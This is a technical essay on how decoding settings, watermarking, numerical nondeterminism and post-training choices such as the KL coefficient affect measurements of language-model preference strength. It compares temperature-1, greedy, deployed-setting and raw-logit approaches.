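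A fixed decoding setting would matter less if providers disclosed it. The three companies' migration guides don't give the default temperature or truncation. The error message for GPT-5 nano gives a default temperature of 1, but no top-p or top-k. If repeated draws give the same answer to many questions, the researcher can't turn truncation off to check whether it caused the agreement.

Ratios and indifference points are still usable if the hidden temperature stays constant and the provider doesn't truncate. But a researcher can't compare preference strength between a Claude model and a Gemini model, because nobody outside the companies knows whether both run at the same temperature.

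Settings that a service silently ignores are worse than settings it rejects, because the experiment still runs and its data is labeled with settings that were never applied. Google's two models ignore settings this way, and so do some intermediaries, such as OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Sonnet 5 with a custom temperature succeeds, but the temperature has no effect. OpenRouter treats Opus 4.7 the same way. If two researchers send identical settings to the same Claude model, one can therefore get an error from Anthropic while the other gets a normal-looking answer from OpenRouter.

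Suppose a study requests temperature 0, but the gateway drops the setting and the model samples at T = 1. The study asks each question once and records the answer as the model's top choice. When the model splits 70/30 between two answers, the recorded favorite has a 30% chance of being wrong. A temperature sweep would also be misleading, because choice shares would be the same at every requested temperature and the researcher might report that the preferences are robust.

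Correcting for the requested temperature makes the estimate less accurate if the provider ignored that setting. If a researcher requests T = 0.5 but the provider samples at T = 1, multiplying the log odds by 0.5 turns a true 70/30 preference into 60/40. Papers should therefore report which service received the requests and whether it applied the settings, as well as the values requested. The repeat-agreement check from the previous section can also reveal a dropped setting.

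### Reasoning that can't be turned off

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, always reasons before answering. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that disable reasoning return an error, as do requests that force the model to call a particular tool, which would otherwise be another way to get a choice in a fixed format. Anthropic had already removed prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's reply. Limiting the output to one token doesn't produce a one-token answer, because the reasoning counts toward the limit.

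Structured outputs can still restrict the final answer to A or B, but the model has already reasoned by then, so the formula for single-token answers doesn't apply. The API doesn't return the reasoning text by default, though developers can request a summary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less restrictive because it lets developers turn off reasoning before the answer when the effort level is "high" or below.

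Changes in defaults can also alter an experiment without anyone editing the prompt. A request that doesn't mention reasoning gets a direct answer from Opus 4.8 but an answer after reasoning from Opus 5. A researcher who reruns an old study and changes only the model's name would therefore be comparing choice shares from direct answers with choice shares from answers after reasoning. The researcher can avoid this on Opus 5 by explicitly disabling reasoning, but can't do so on Opus 5.5.

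The remaining control is the effort level, which affects how much the model reasons. It doesn't rescale the logits as temperature does, so an effort sweep can't replace a temperature sweep. The levels also aren't comparable across models. Anthropic recalibrated them for Opus 5, and finds that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level.

### How a watermark changes the random numbers

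Anthropic now uses the random part of token selection to mark text as Claude's. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a decoder normally uses a random number to choose between plausible words. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see any pattern, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices in a long text match the key more often than they would by chance.

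Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act and applies it worldwide, including to text generated through its API. It has also been adding the watermark to older models. In November 2026, Anthropic added it to Sonnet 4.6, which Buchanan and Foster had used in their portfolio experiment. They had published their results four months earlier.

According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the key and the recent tokens produce a seed, the seed produces a score for each candidate token, and the decoder then makes a draw that favors candidates with good scores. Anthropic says its method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. In that paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues call the final step tournament sampling.

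In the simplest tournament, the decoder draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities. The seed has given every token a score of 0 or 1, each equally likely. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin flip settles ties. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%:

| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% |
| Same as B | Same as A | 70% |

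In the first row, A wins unless both candidates are B, which happens 0.3² = 9% of the time. In the second row, A wins only if both candidates are A, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. The scores differ in each direction a quarter of the time and match half the time. For any starting probability p, the average is

¼ [1 − (1 − p)²] + ¼ p² + ½ p = p

The watermark therefore preserves the model's probabilities on average over the possible scores, and in that sense it doesn't bias Claude towards particular words. But this average is over many different seeds, whereas a preference experiment sends the same prompt repeatedly.

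### Whether repeated answers are still independent

Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of dice. If they start from a randomly chosen digit, the game is as random as any other, but if every game started from the same digit, the rolls would always be the same. In the text watermark, the starting point depends partly on the preceding words, which are the same at the end of identical prompts.

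The effect could be large. The SynthID-Text paper mainly uses 30 tournament rounds, each with new scores, with the winners advancing to the next round. If the scores are held fixed, the result after 30 rounds is almost certain. For a 70/30 preference, two answers that share their scores would agree about 98% of the time, compared with 58% for independent draws. Twenty such answers would provide little more information than one. The researcher would usually see a split close to 100/0, and about 30% of the time the less preferred option would appear to be the favorite.

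Different questions might also share scores, because preference prompts usually end with the same instruction, such as "Answer only A or B", and SynthID-Text builds its seed from only the last four tokens. If those tokens come from the end of the prompt, every question in the study would use the same scores for A and B.

The model would then answer "A" whenever its probability of A was above some fixed threshold. If the threshold were 80%, an option that wins 70% of the time would lose whenever it was labeled A and win whenever it was labeled B, giving it a pooled share of 50% and no measured preference. An option that wins 90% of the time would win in both orders, for a pooled share of 100%. To the researcher, this would look like greedy decoding with a strong position bias towards B.

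Dathathri and colleagues recognize the general problem. Their method turns the watermark off when the recent tokens have already appeared in the same reply, and it can extend that check to earlier replies. In their main experiments they check only within a reply, which they acknowledge somewhat reduces the variety between replies to the same prompt.

Anthropic's account doesn't make clear how much of this applies to Claude. It doesn't specify how many preceding words the seed uses, whether they include words from the prompt, whether the system checks for repeated contexts across requests, or whether the watermark covers the first word of a reply. A careful design would probably leave the first few tokens unmarked, because otherwise many unrelated conversations would begin with the same noise. The watermark would then not affect answers that are a single letter.

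Anthropic also says that the watermark isn't applied where one continuation is clearly best, as after "2 + 2 =", but it can easily act on a nearly even choice between A and B. We don't know whether repeated answers from a watermarked Claude model are independent draws, so researchers should check this before computing standard errors that assume independence.

Researchers could test the watermark's effect directly on Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which may lose the watermark at non-default settings. They could find a question that splits fairly evenly, collect a few hundred single-letter answers at the default temperature of 1, and repeat this at 0.99. The change in temperature moves a 70% share only to 70.2%, so if agreement between repeats at that share fell from near 100% to near 58%, the watermark would be the likely cause. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the watermark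 could still be active at 0.99. Anthropic says only that it may be unreliable at non-default settings.

The same footnote complicates temperature sweeps on these models. Answers at T = 1 carry the watermark while answers at T = 0.5 may not, so a sweep may change both the temperature and the watermarking. If repeated answers do share their random numbers, the model could appear more consistent at the higher temperature.

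Newer Claude models need a different check. One option is to add an irrelevant ending that varies between prompts, such as a random reference number, and compare how often responses agree when the ending is the same with how often they agree across different endings. Much higher agreement with the same ending would be consistent with shared random numbers but wouldn't prove that they were shared, because even invisible changes to a prompt can change the logits. Varying the ending in every request is still sensible because it makes shared seeds less likely, though the result is an average over slightly different prompts.

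### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Greedy decoding can give different answers from run to run, even though it uses no random numbers. The logits can change slightly between runs because computers round the result of each addition, and the order of additions affects the rounding.

The bfloat16 number format, common in AI chips, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real systems often keep more digits while adding, which makes the differences caused by the order of addition smaller, but computing one logit involves an enormous number of additions.

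The order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software often divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the result in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the team rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower.

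Short answers vary less because they have fewer tokens at which two runs can diverge. The near-perfect repeatability in GYROval at temperature 0 illustrates this. Reasoning gives small differences more chances to grow. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding in bfloat16. Changing the number of chips, their type or the batch size shifted its accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

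A split at temperature 0 is evidence of a near-tie, because rounding can reverse a greedy choice only when the two logits are almost equal. Reading a split of 992 to 8 as a preference share would wrongly suggest a gap of 4.8 logits, which is a very strong preference.

If rounding adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits, an option with a lead of 0.01 logits would win 69% of greedy answers but 50.2% of answers sampled at T = 1. An option with a lead of 0.1 logits would win practically every greedy answer and 52.5% of sampled ones. Greedy shares can therefore be misleading, because they measure the lead relative to rounding error, which depends on the hardware and on other people's requests.

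Repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent, since requests sent close together can be processed in similar batches. More repetitions in the same few minutes would then make the estimate look more precise than it is. A split between answers at temperature 0 is best reported as a measure of repeatability, separately from preference strength.

Rounding matters much less for direct answers sampled at T = 1. An error of 0.02 logits moves a 70% share by about 0.4 percentage points, while the sampling error from twenty answers is about 10 points. A more serious risk is that the provider changes the model behind a name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated that model in June, August, October and November 2026. Answers collected under that name over several months could come from several sets of weights, and no decoding setting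 would correct for that.

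## Whether any setting gives the model's own choice distribution

The same logits can produce a 70/30 split at T = 1, 84.5/15.5 at T = 0.5, and 100/0 under greedy decoding. A researcher who reports one of these as the model's own choice distribution needs a reason for picking it. The four main candidates are sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, greedy decoding, the setting a deployed product uses, and the raw logits.

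### The case for each candidate

Preference studies often use a temperature of 1. Buchanan and Foster do so because it "preserves the native logit scale". Mazeika and colleagues describe 1.0 as the default temperature for language modeling, and Autenrieth used the default with GPT-5.1 to capture typical behavior. In *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*, a post she wrote with the chatbot Grok for the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan argues that sampling at temperature 1 draws from the probabilities the model learned, because only that value leaves the softmax unchanged, and that a temperature of zero is an intervention.

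A default is a convention that a provider can change, and T = 1 captures typical behavior only if products run at T = 1. Of these reasons, only the blog post's argument is about the model itself. But dividing any logits by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the argument also needs a reason to think that the size of the logits is meaningful.

Greedy decoding removes the decoder's noise, but it also discards how much more probable the chosen option was than the alternatives. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, set temperature to 0 and top-p to 0.01 to compare the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in moral dilemmas. They argue that the resulting rankings reflect genuine propensities because the rankings barely change between runs.

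When the researchers also allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract comparisons, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Forced choice had turned all of these into decisive preferences. A neutral answer doesn't prove that the two values were tied, since "depends" can be the most likely reply even when the model clearly favors one value. But leaving out the neutral comparisons raised the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated values and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7, which suggests that many of the forced answers carried little information.

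Greedy answers can still produce a graded score. Mahajan and colleagues asked about each pair of values in five wordings and both orders, then computed win rates. A value that wins in every wording has a more robust lead than one that wins in three of five. These win rates measure how consistently a preference holds across contexts, which differs from the choice share on a single prompt.

A simpler reason to use the deployed setting is that users encounter it. But it can't define a property of the model, because a developer can change it without changing the weights, as Qwen did when it revised the recommended temperature and top-p on a model card.

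Raw logits are computed before any decoding, so they have no sampling error and truncation can't delete them. This makes them better data than sampled answers, but it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a temperature. For single-token answers, a logit gap of 0.85 is equivalent to a 70% share at T = 1, so if the choice of T = 1 is arbitrary, the scale of the logits is too.

### The rescaling objection

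A language model's last step usually multiplies its internal state by a matrix to produce the logits. Doubling every number in that matrix doubles every logit. Sampling the altered model at T = 2 then gives every token the same probability as sampling the original at T = 1, because dividing the logits by the temperature undoes the doubling.

The original model at T = 1 and the altered model at T = 2 therefore behave identically. But if a researcher samples both at T = 1, the original splits 70/30 and the altered one splits 84.5/15.5. Anyone who holds that T = 1 always gives a model's own distribution must conclude that the second model has stronger preferences, although people using the two systems could never tell them apart. The same argument works with any positive number in place of 2.

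Researchers can even choose the scale of a model's logits when they fine-tune it. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen levels of risk aversion, their usual procedure set κ (the number of logits per unit of utility) from the spread of the original model's logit gaps. For the nearly risk-neutral target, this made the gaps too small to distinguish from rounding error. They therefore fixed κ at 1, which they chose over 2 and 4 mainly because it gave better consistency scores. How decisively the fine-tuned model chooses at T = 1 depends partly on that choice of κ.

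The objection is right that the number 1 is not special in itself, but it doesn't settle whether training can tie a model's weights to a particular temperature.

### What pretraining fixes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers normally compute that probability at T = 1. If, in a certain kind of passage, one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.611. Doubling its logits raises the loss to 0.677, and halving them raises it to 0.631.

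Training therefore pushes the logits towards the size at which T = 1 reproduces the frequencies in the text. If someone doubled the final matrix and resumed training with the same loss, the logits would tend to shrink back. If a developer had computed the loss at T = 2 from the start, the logits would have come out about twice as large, and T = 2 would match the text. The objection is therefore right that T = 1 is special only because of training, but for a pretrained model that is a real reason to treat it differently from other temperatures.

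Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop a more general version of this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where it gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is correct 70% of the time. If it were correct only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by becoming less confident on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available, and argue that pretraining should find improvements that are easy to learn.

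The paper tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers per question at T = 1 and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models (pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. The paper also cites earlier evidence about next-token probabilities in base models, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

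The match is worse for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that even large base models accumulate errors as they write, and that lowering the temperature can correct the resulting excess randomness. Errors can't accumulate this way when the answer is a single letter.

For a base model, then, T = 1 without truncation is arguably the native setting, but the resulting distribution is a prediction of text. If a base model gives "A" a probability of 70% after a question about preferences, the most natural interpretation is that about 70% of such documents would continue with "A". That may be an accurate estimate of what writers would choose, but it doesn't establish how strongly the model prefers A, if at all.

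Fine-tuning can give T = 1 a similarly definite meaning. In a later part of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which six citizens voted on each question. The loss compared the model's probabilities at T = 1 with the vote shares, so if the assembly voted four to two for A, the target was 67%. A 67% share from the trained model is therefore an estimate of the assembly's vote, and sampling at any other temperature would distort it.

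### Beta, a temperature built into the weights

Most preference studies use chat models, which have had further training after pretraining. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system gives each answer y a reward r(y), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a fixed prompt, the trained model π maximizes

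Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the risk-aversion β in the portfolio experiment. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective originated in control theory, and researchers began using it for language models in 2019.

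*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π. The probabilities have to sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

which is the same as

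π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[r(y)/β]

Now take two single-token answers, A and B. If g₀ is the reference model's logit gap, the trained model's gap is

g = g₀ + (r_A − r_B) / β

Halving β doubles the reward's contribution to every logit gap, just as halving the temperature would. Unlike temperature, β cannot be changed after training, because its effect is in the weights. Changing β also does not affect g₀, whereas the sampling temperature divides the whole gap. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats these as two separate operations, tempering the reference model and tilting it towards the reward. Changing β and changing the temperature have the same effect only if the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The formula is then a softmax of the rewards with β as its temperature, a special case that *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces to earlier work on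 reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference model leans towards B by 0.5 logits, and A earns 0.1 more reward than B:

| β | Reward's part of the gap | Total gap | A's share at T = 1 | A's share at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 44% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 95% |

Sampling temperature never changes which answer is most likely, but changing β can. Two developers could start from the same reference model, use the same rewards, and end up with models that favor different answers because they chose different values of β.

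β can also turn weak human preferences into strong model preferences. Suppose the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices of human raters who favor A over B by 55 to 45, a reward difference of 0.2. If the reference model is indifferent, training with β = 0.1 produces a model that chooses A 88% of the time at T = 1. That figure describes the model's behavior correctly, but as a measure of how strongly anyone favored A, it is badly inflated.

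A researcher also cannot work backwards from the choice share to the reward. The reward difference is β(g − g₀), and outsiders usually know neither β nor g₀ for a closed model. Even insiders would face another scale problem, because doubling both the rewards and β leaves the best policy unchanged. They could recover only the reward divided by β from the trained weights, just as a researcher can recover only κ divided by T from choices.

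Some training uses no penalty, so β is zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that this encourages the model to put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. In the two-answer case, expected reward keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The final gap depends on when training stops and how large its steps were. At T = 1, a model trained for longer could therefore appear to have stronger preferences.

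The formula describes an ideal endpoint. Real training stops before reaching it, uses the same weights for every prompt, and usually rewards whole replies rather than single letters, so halving β won't exactly double the reward's part of each gap. The formula still shows that a chat model's gaps at T = 1 depend on training choices unrelated to how much better one option is than another.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

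Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This fits their theory, since pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies, unlike direct preference optimization, use a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. The comparison covers only one family of models.

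Other work measures how concentrated the probabilities are, rather than whether they are right. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) uses a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For a single two-way choice, the branching factor is 1.84 for a 70/30 split and 1.06 for a 99/1 split. Post-training lowered the factor sharply, but the stage that mattered most varied with the training recipe and model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a later account of the same work, adds that written reasoning extends the concentration to later parts of the answer and makes the output less sensitive to decoding settings.

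The evidence suggests that post-training does more than multiply every logit by a constant, a change that a researcher could undo by raising the temperature. *LLM Probability Concentration* argues that much of the narrowing after post-training comes from a few stylistic tokens, such as an opening "Sure", which steer the model towards a narrow range of continuations it already had. A measured fall in the branching factor may therefore be a poor guide to the gap between two answer letters.

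*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared temperature changes with fine-tuning as ways to make a model's outputs follow a target distribution. Adjusting temperature did worse than fine-tuning, even when the best temperature was chosen for each prompt after the fact. The paper's explanation is that temperature can flatten or sharpen what a model already favors but can't move probability to outputs the model ranks low.

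Reasoning can instead make a model underconfident. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, this happened with base models that reasoned through math problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples. Calibrating those models would take a lower temperature, rather than the higher one an overconfident chat model would need.

For factual questions, a researcher can fit the temperature using questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) says that reinforcement learning and reasoning both put the calibration from pretraining at risk, and describes methods that choose T this way to restore it. Preference questions have no correct answers to fit to. A researcher could instead choose the temperature that best matches human survey results, but that would give a calibrated forecast of people's answers, not the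 strength of the model's own preference.

### When training used a different sampler

Reinforcement learning needs sampled answers, called rollouts, and developers don't always sample them at T = 1 without truncation. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 come from a different distribution than the plain softmax gives. So the argument that training gives T = 1 a special status depends on how the developer handles this mismatch.

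One solution is to use the same settings in the sampler and the training program. If rollouts are sampled at T = 0.6, the training program also divides the logits by 0.6 before computing probabilities. If the sampler truncates, the training program removes the same tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this treatment of truncation and cites Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as an example, although its own experiments avoid the issue by sampling at temperature 1 with truncation off.

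When a model is trained with matched settings, the rewards are for answers sampled from the distribution at the training setting. If that setting is T = 0.6 and the split there is 70/30, the split at T = 1 is 62/38. Anyone who accepts the training argument for a base model should then regard 70/30 as the native split, because this stage of training didn't use T = 1. Where truncation removes an answer, the update at that step doesn't directly train the answer's logit, so its probability at T = 1 may be left over from earlier training.

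The developer may instead ignore the mismatch, a case that Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) analyze in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Training raises the probability of tokens from answers that score above average and lowers it for the rest. Adding the same bonus to every answer's score has no effect on average if sampling and training use the same distribution, because the resulting changes in token probability cancel, but they don't cancel if the sampler is colder.

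If a model splits 70/30 between two tokens at T = 1, sampling its rollouts at T = 0.5 changes the split to 84.5/15.5. A uniform bonus then moves each logit in proportion to the sampler's probability minus the model's, which is +0.145 for the first token and −0.145 for the second. This widens the gap between them, and a uniform penalty narrows it. Wang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a bonus sharpens the model under any sampler that gives likely tokens more probability than the model does, including top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect.

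They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, and compared two ways of handling answers that ran past the length limit. Leaving those answers out of the update acted as a net bonus and made the model's probabilities more concentrated. Counting them as failures acted as a net penalty and made the probabilities more spread out. With exact sampling at T = 1, the difference between the two methods almost vanished. They measured this on math text, so it is unknown how far the change carries over to answers about preferences.

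They also surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, 7 had a mismatch and didn't correct it. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) lists an extreme setting for its rollouts, with T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and min-p 0.75. If the software applied temperature first, this min-p alone would have removed the less likely of two answers whenever the split at T = 1 was more uneven than about 54/46. The paper describes its correction for the sampler as inexact.

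The size of these effects varies. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), truncating the rollouts barely changed the trained model. Changing their temperature had a larger effect, but mostly traded accuracy on a single attempt against the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. An unusual training sampler is therefore a reason to doubt that T = 1 is native, but a researcher can't infer from it how far off T = 1 is.

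### Matching the setting to the question

Base models have a native setting in a fairly clear sense. For most chat models, the evidence doesn't identify one, and a researcher would need the full training history even to argue for one. But many studies don't need a native distribution, because they address one of three more specific questions, each with its own best setting.

| Question | Setting | What to report |
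|---|---|---|
| How will a deployed system act? | The product's own, including its system prompt and reasoning mode | How often it takes each action |
| Which option do the weights rank higher? | Raw logits; otherwise any known temperature without truncation | Which option leads, after correcting for position |
| How strongly does the model prefer it? | Raw logits, or untruncated answers at a known temperature | Indifference points and ratios of gaps |

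A test meant to predict a deployed system's behavior needs to use the deployed setting, even if results at that setting poorly reflect the model's weights. Suppose the next token decides whether an agent takes a harmful action, and the model gives that action a probability of 1% at T = 1. Over 100,000 runs, the agent would take the action about 1,000 times at T = 1 and 140 times at T = 0.7. With top-p 0.95, it might never take the action. A test at the wrong setting could therefore miss a risk or exaggerate one. If customers can change the setting, the test should also cover the least restrictive one they can choose.

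The choice of temperature matters much less for the ordering of preferences, so Mahajan and colleagues' greedy setting is a defensible way to measure it. Logits are better because they also show near-ties and allow a correction for position bias. If the model reasons before answering, however, the ordering depends on the sampler as well as the model.

Strength is the hardest of the three. The logit gap is well defined, and researchers can use it to compare the strength of preferences within one model. No decoding setting turns it into an absolute strength, because its size also depends on β, the length of training and the training sampler. Results are most useful when multiplying every logit by a constant would not change them, as with the sum of money at which a model becomes indifferent.

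### What a sceptic and a defender can each maintain

A sceptic about graded strength can agree with the first two rows of the table that models rank options and that deployed systems choose them with measurable frequencies. The sceptic denies that a 90/10 split shows a stronger preference than a 70/30 split in any sense beyond frequency. When a model answers with one token, the variation comes from the decoder, and the scale of the gaps is partly an accident of training. The high rate of neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* also supports this view, because it suggests that forced choice produces apparent preferences where a model would otherwise decline to choose.

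Gap sizes are meaningful, at least for portfolios, because differences in return and risk explained most of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. Decoder noise can't account for this relationship, since nothing was sampled. Multiplying the logits by a constant can't either, because it leaves the proportions between the gaps unchanged.

A defender of graded strength can therefore claim that a model prefers x to y more strongly than it prefers v to w, and can often give a rough ratio between the two strengths. The defender can also cite exchange rates, meaning how much of one good the model treats as equal to a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o about different amounts of wellbeing for different people, found that its fitted utilities closely followed the logarithm of the amount, and calculated exchange rates from those curves. Multiplying all the utilities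 by the same number leaves these rates unchanged. But the researchers dropped any person or group whose utilities fitted the curve poorly, so the published rates come from the cases where the method worked best.

The defender has to give up the claim that a 70% share is in itself a measure of preference strength, along with most comparisons between models or between two training stages of one model. The defender's case is weakest for collections of unrelated outcomes like the 500 in *Utility Engineering*, where most options have no quantity to vary. A researcher could strengthen the case by adding a sum of money to the less preferred option in each pair and raising the sum until the model switches. If pairs with larger logit gaps consistently needed more money, the gaps would predict something other than the decoder's own frequencies. Otherwise, the sceptic's view would be better for those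 outcomes.
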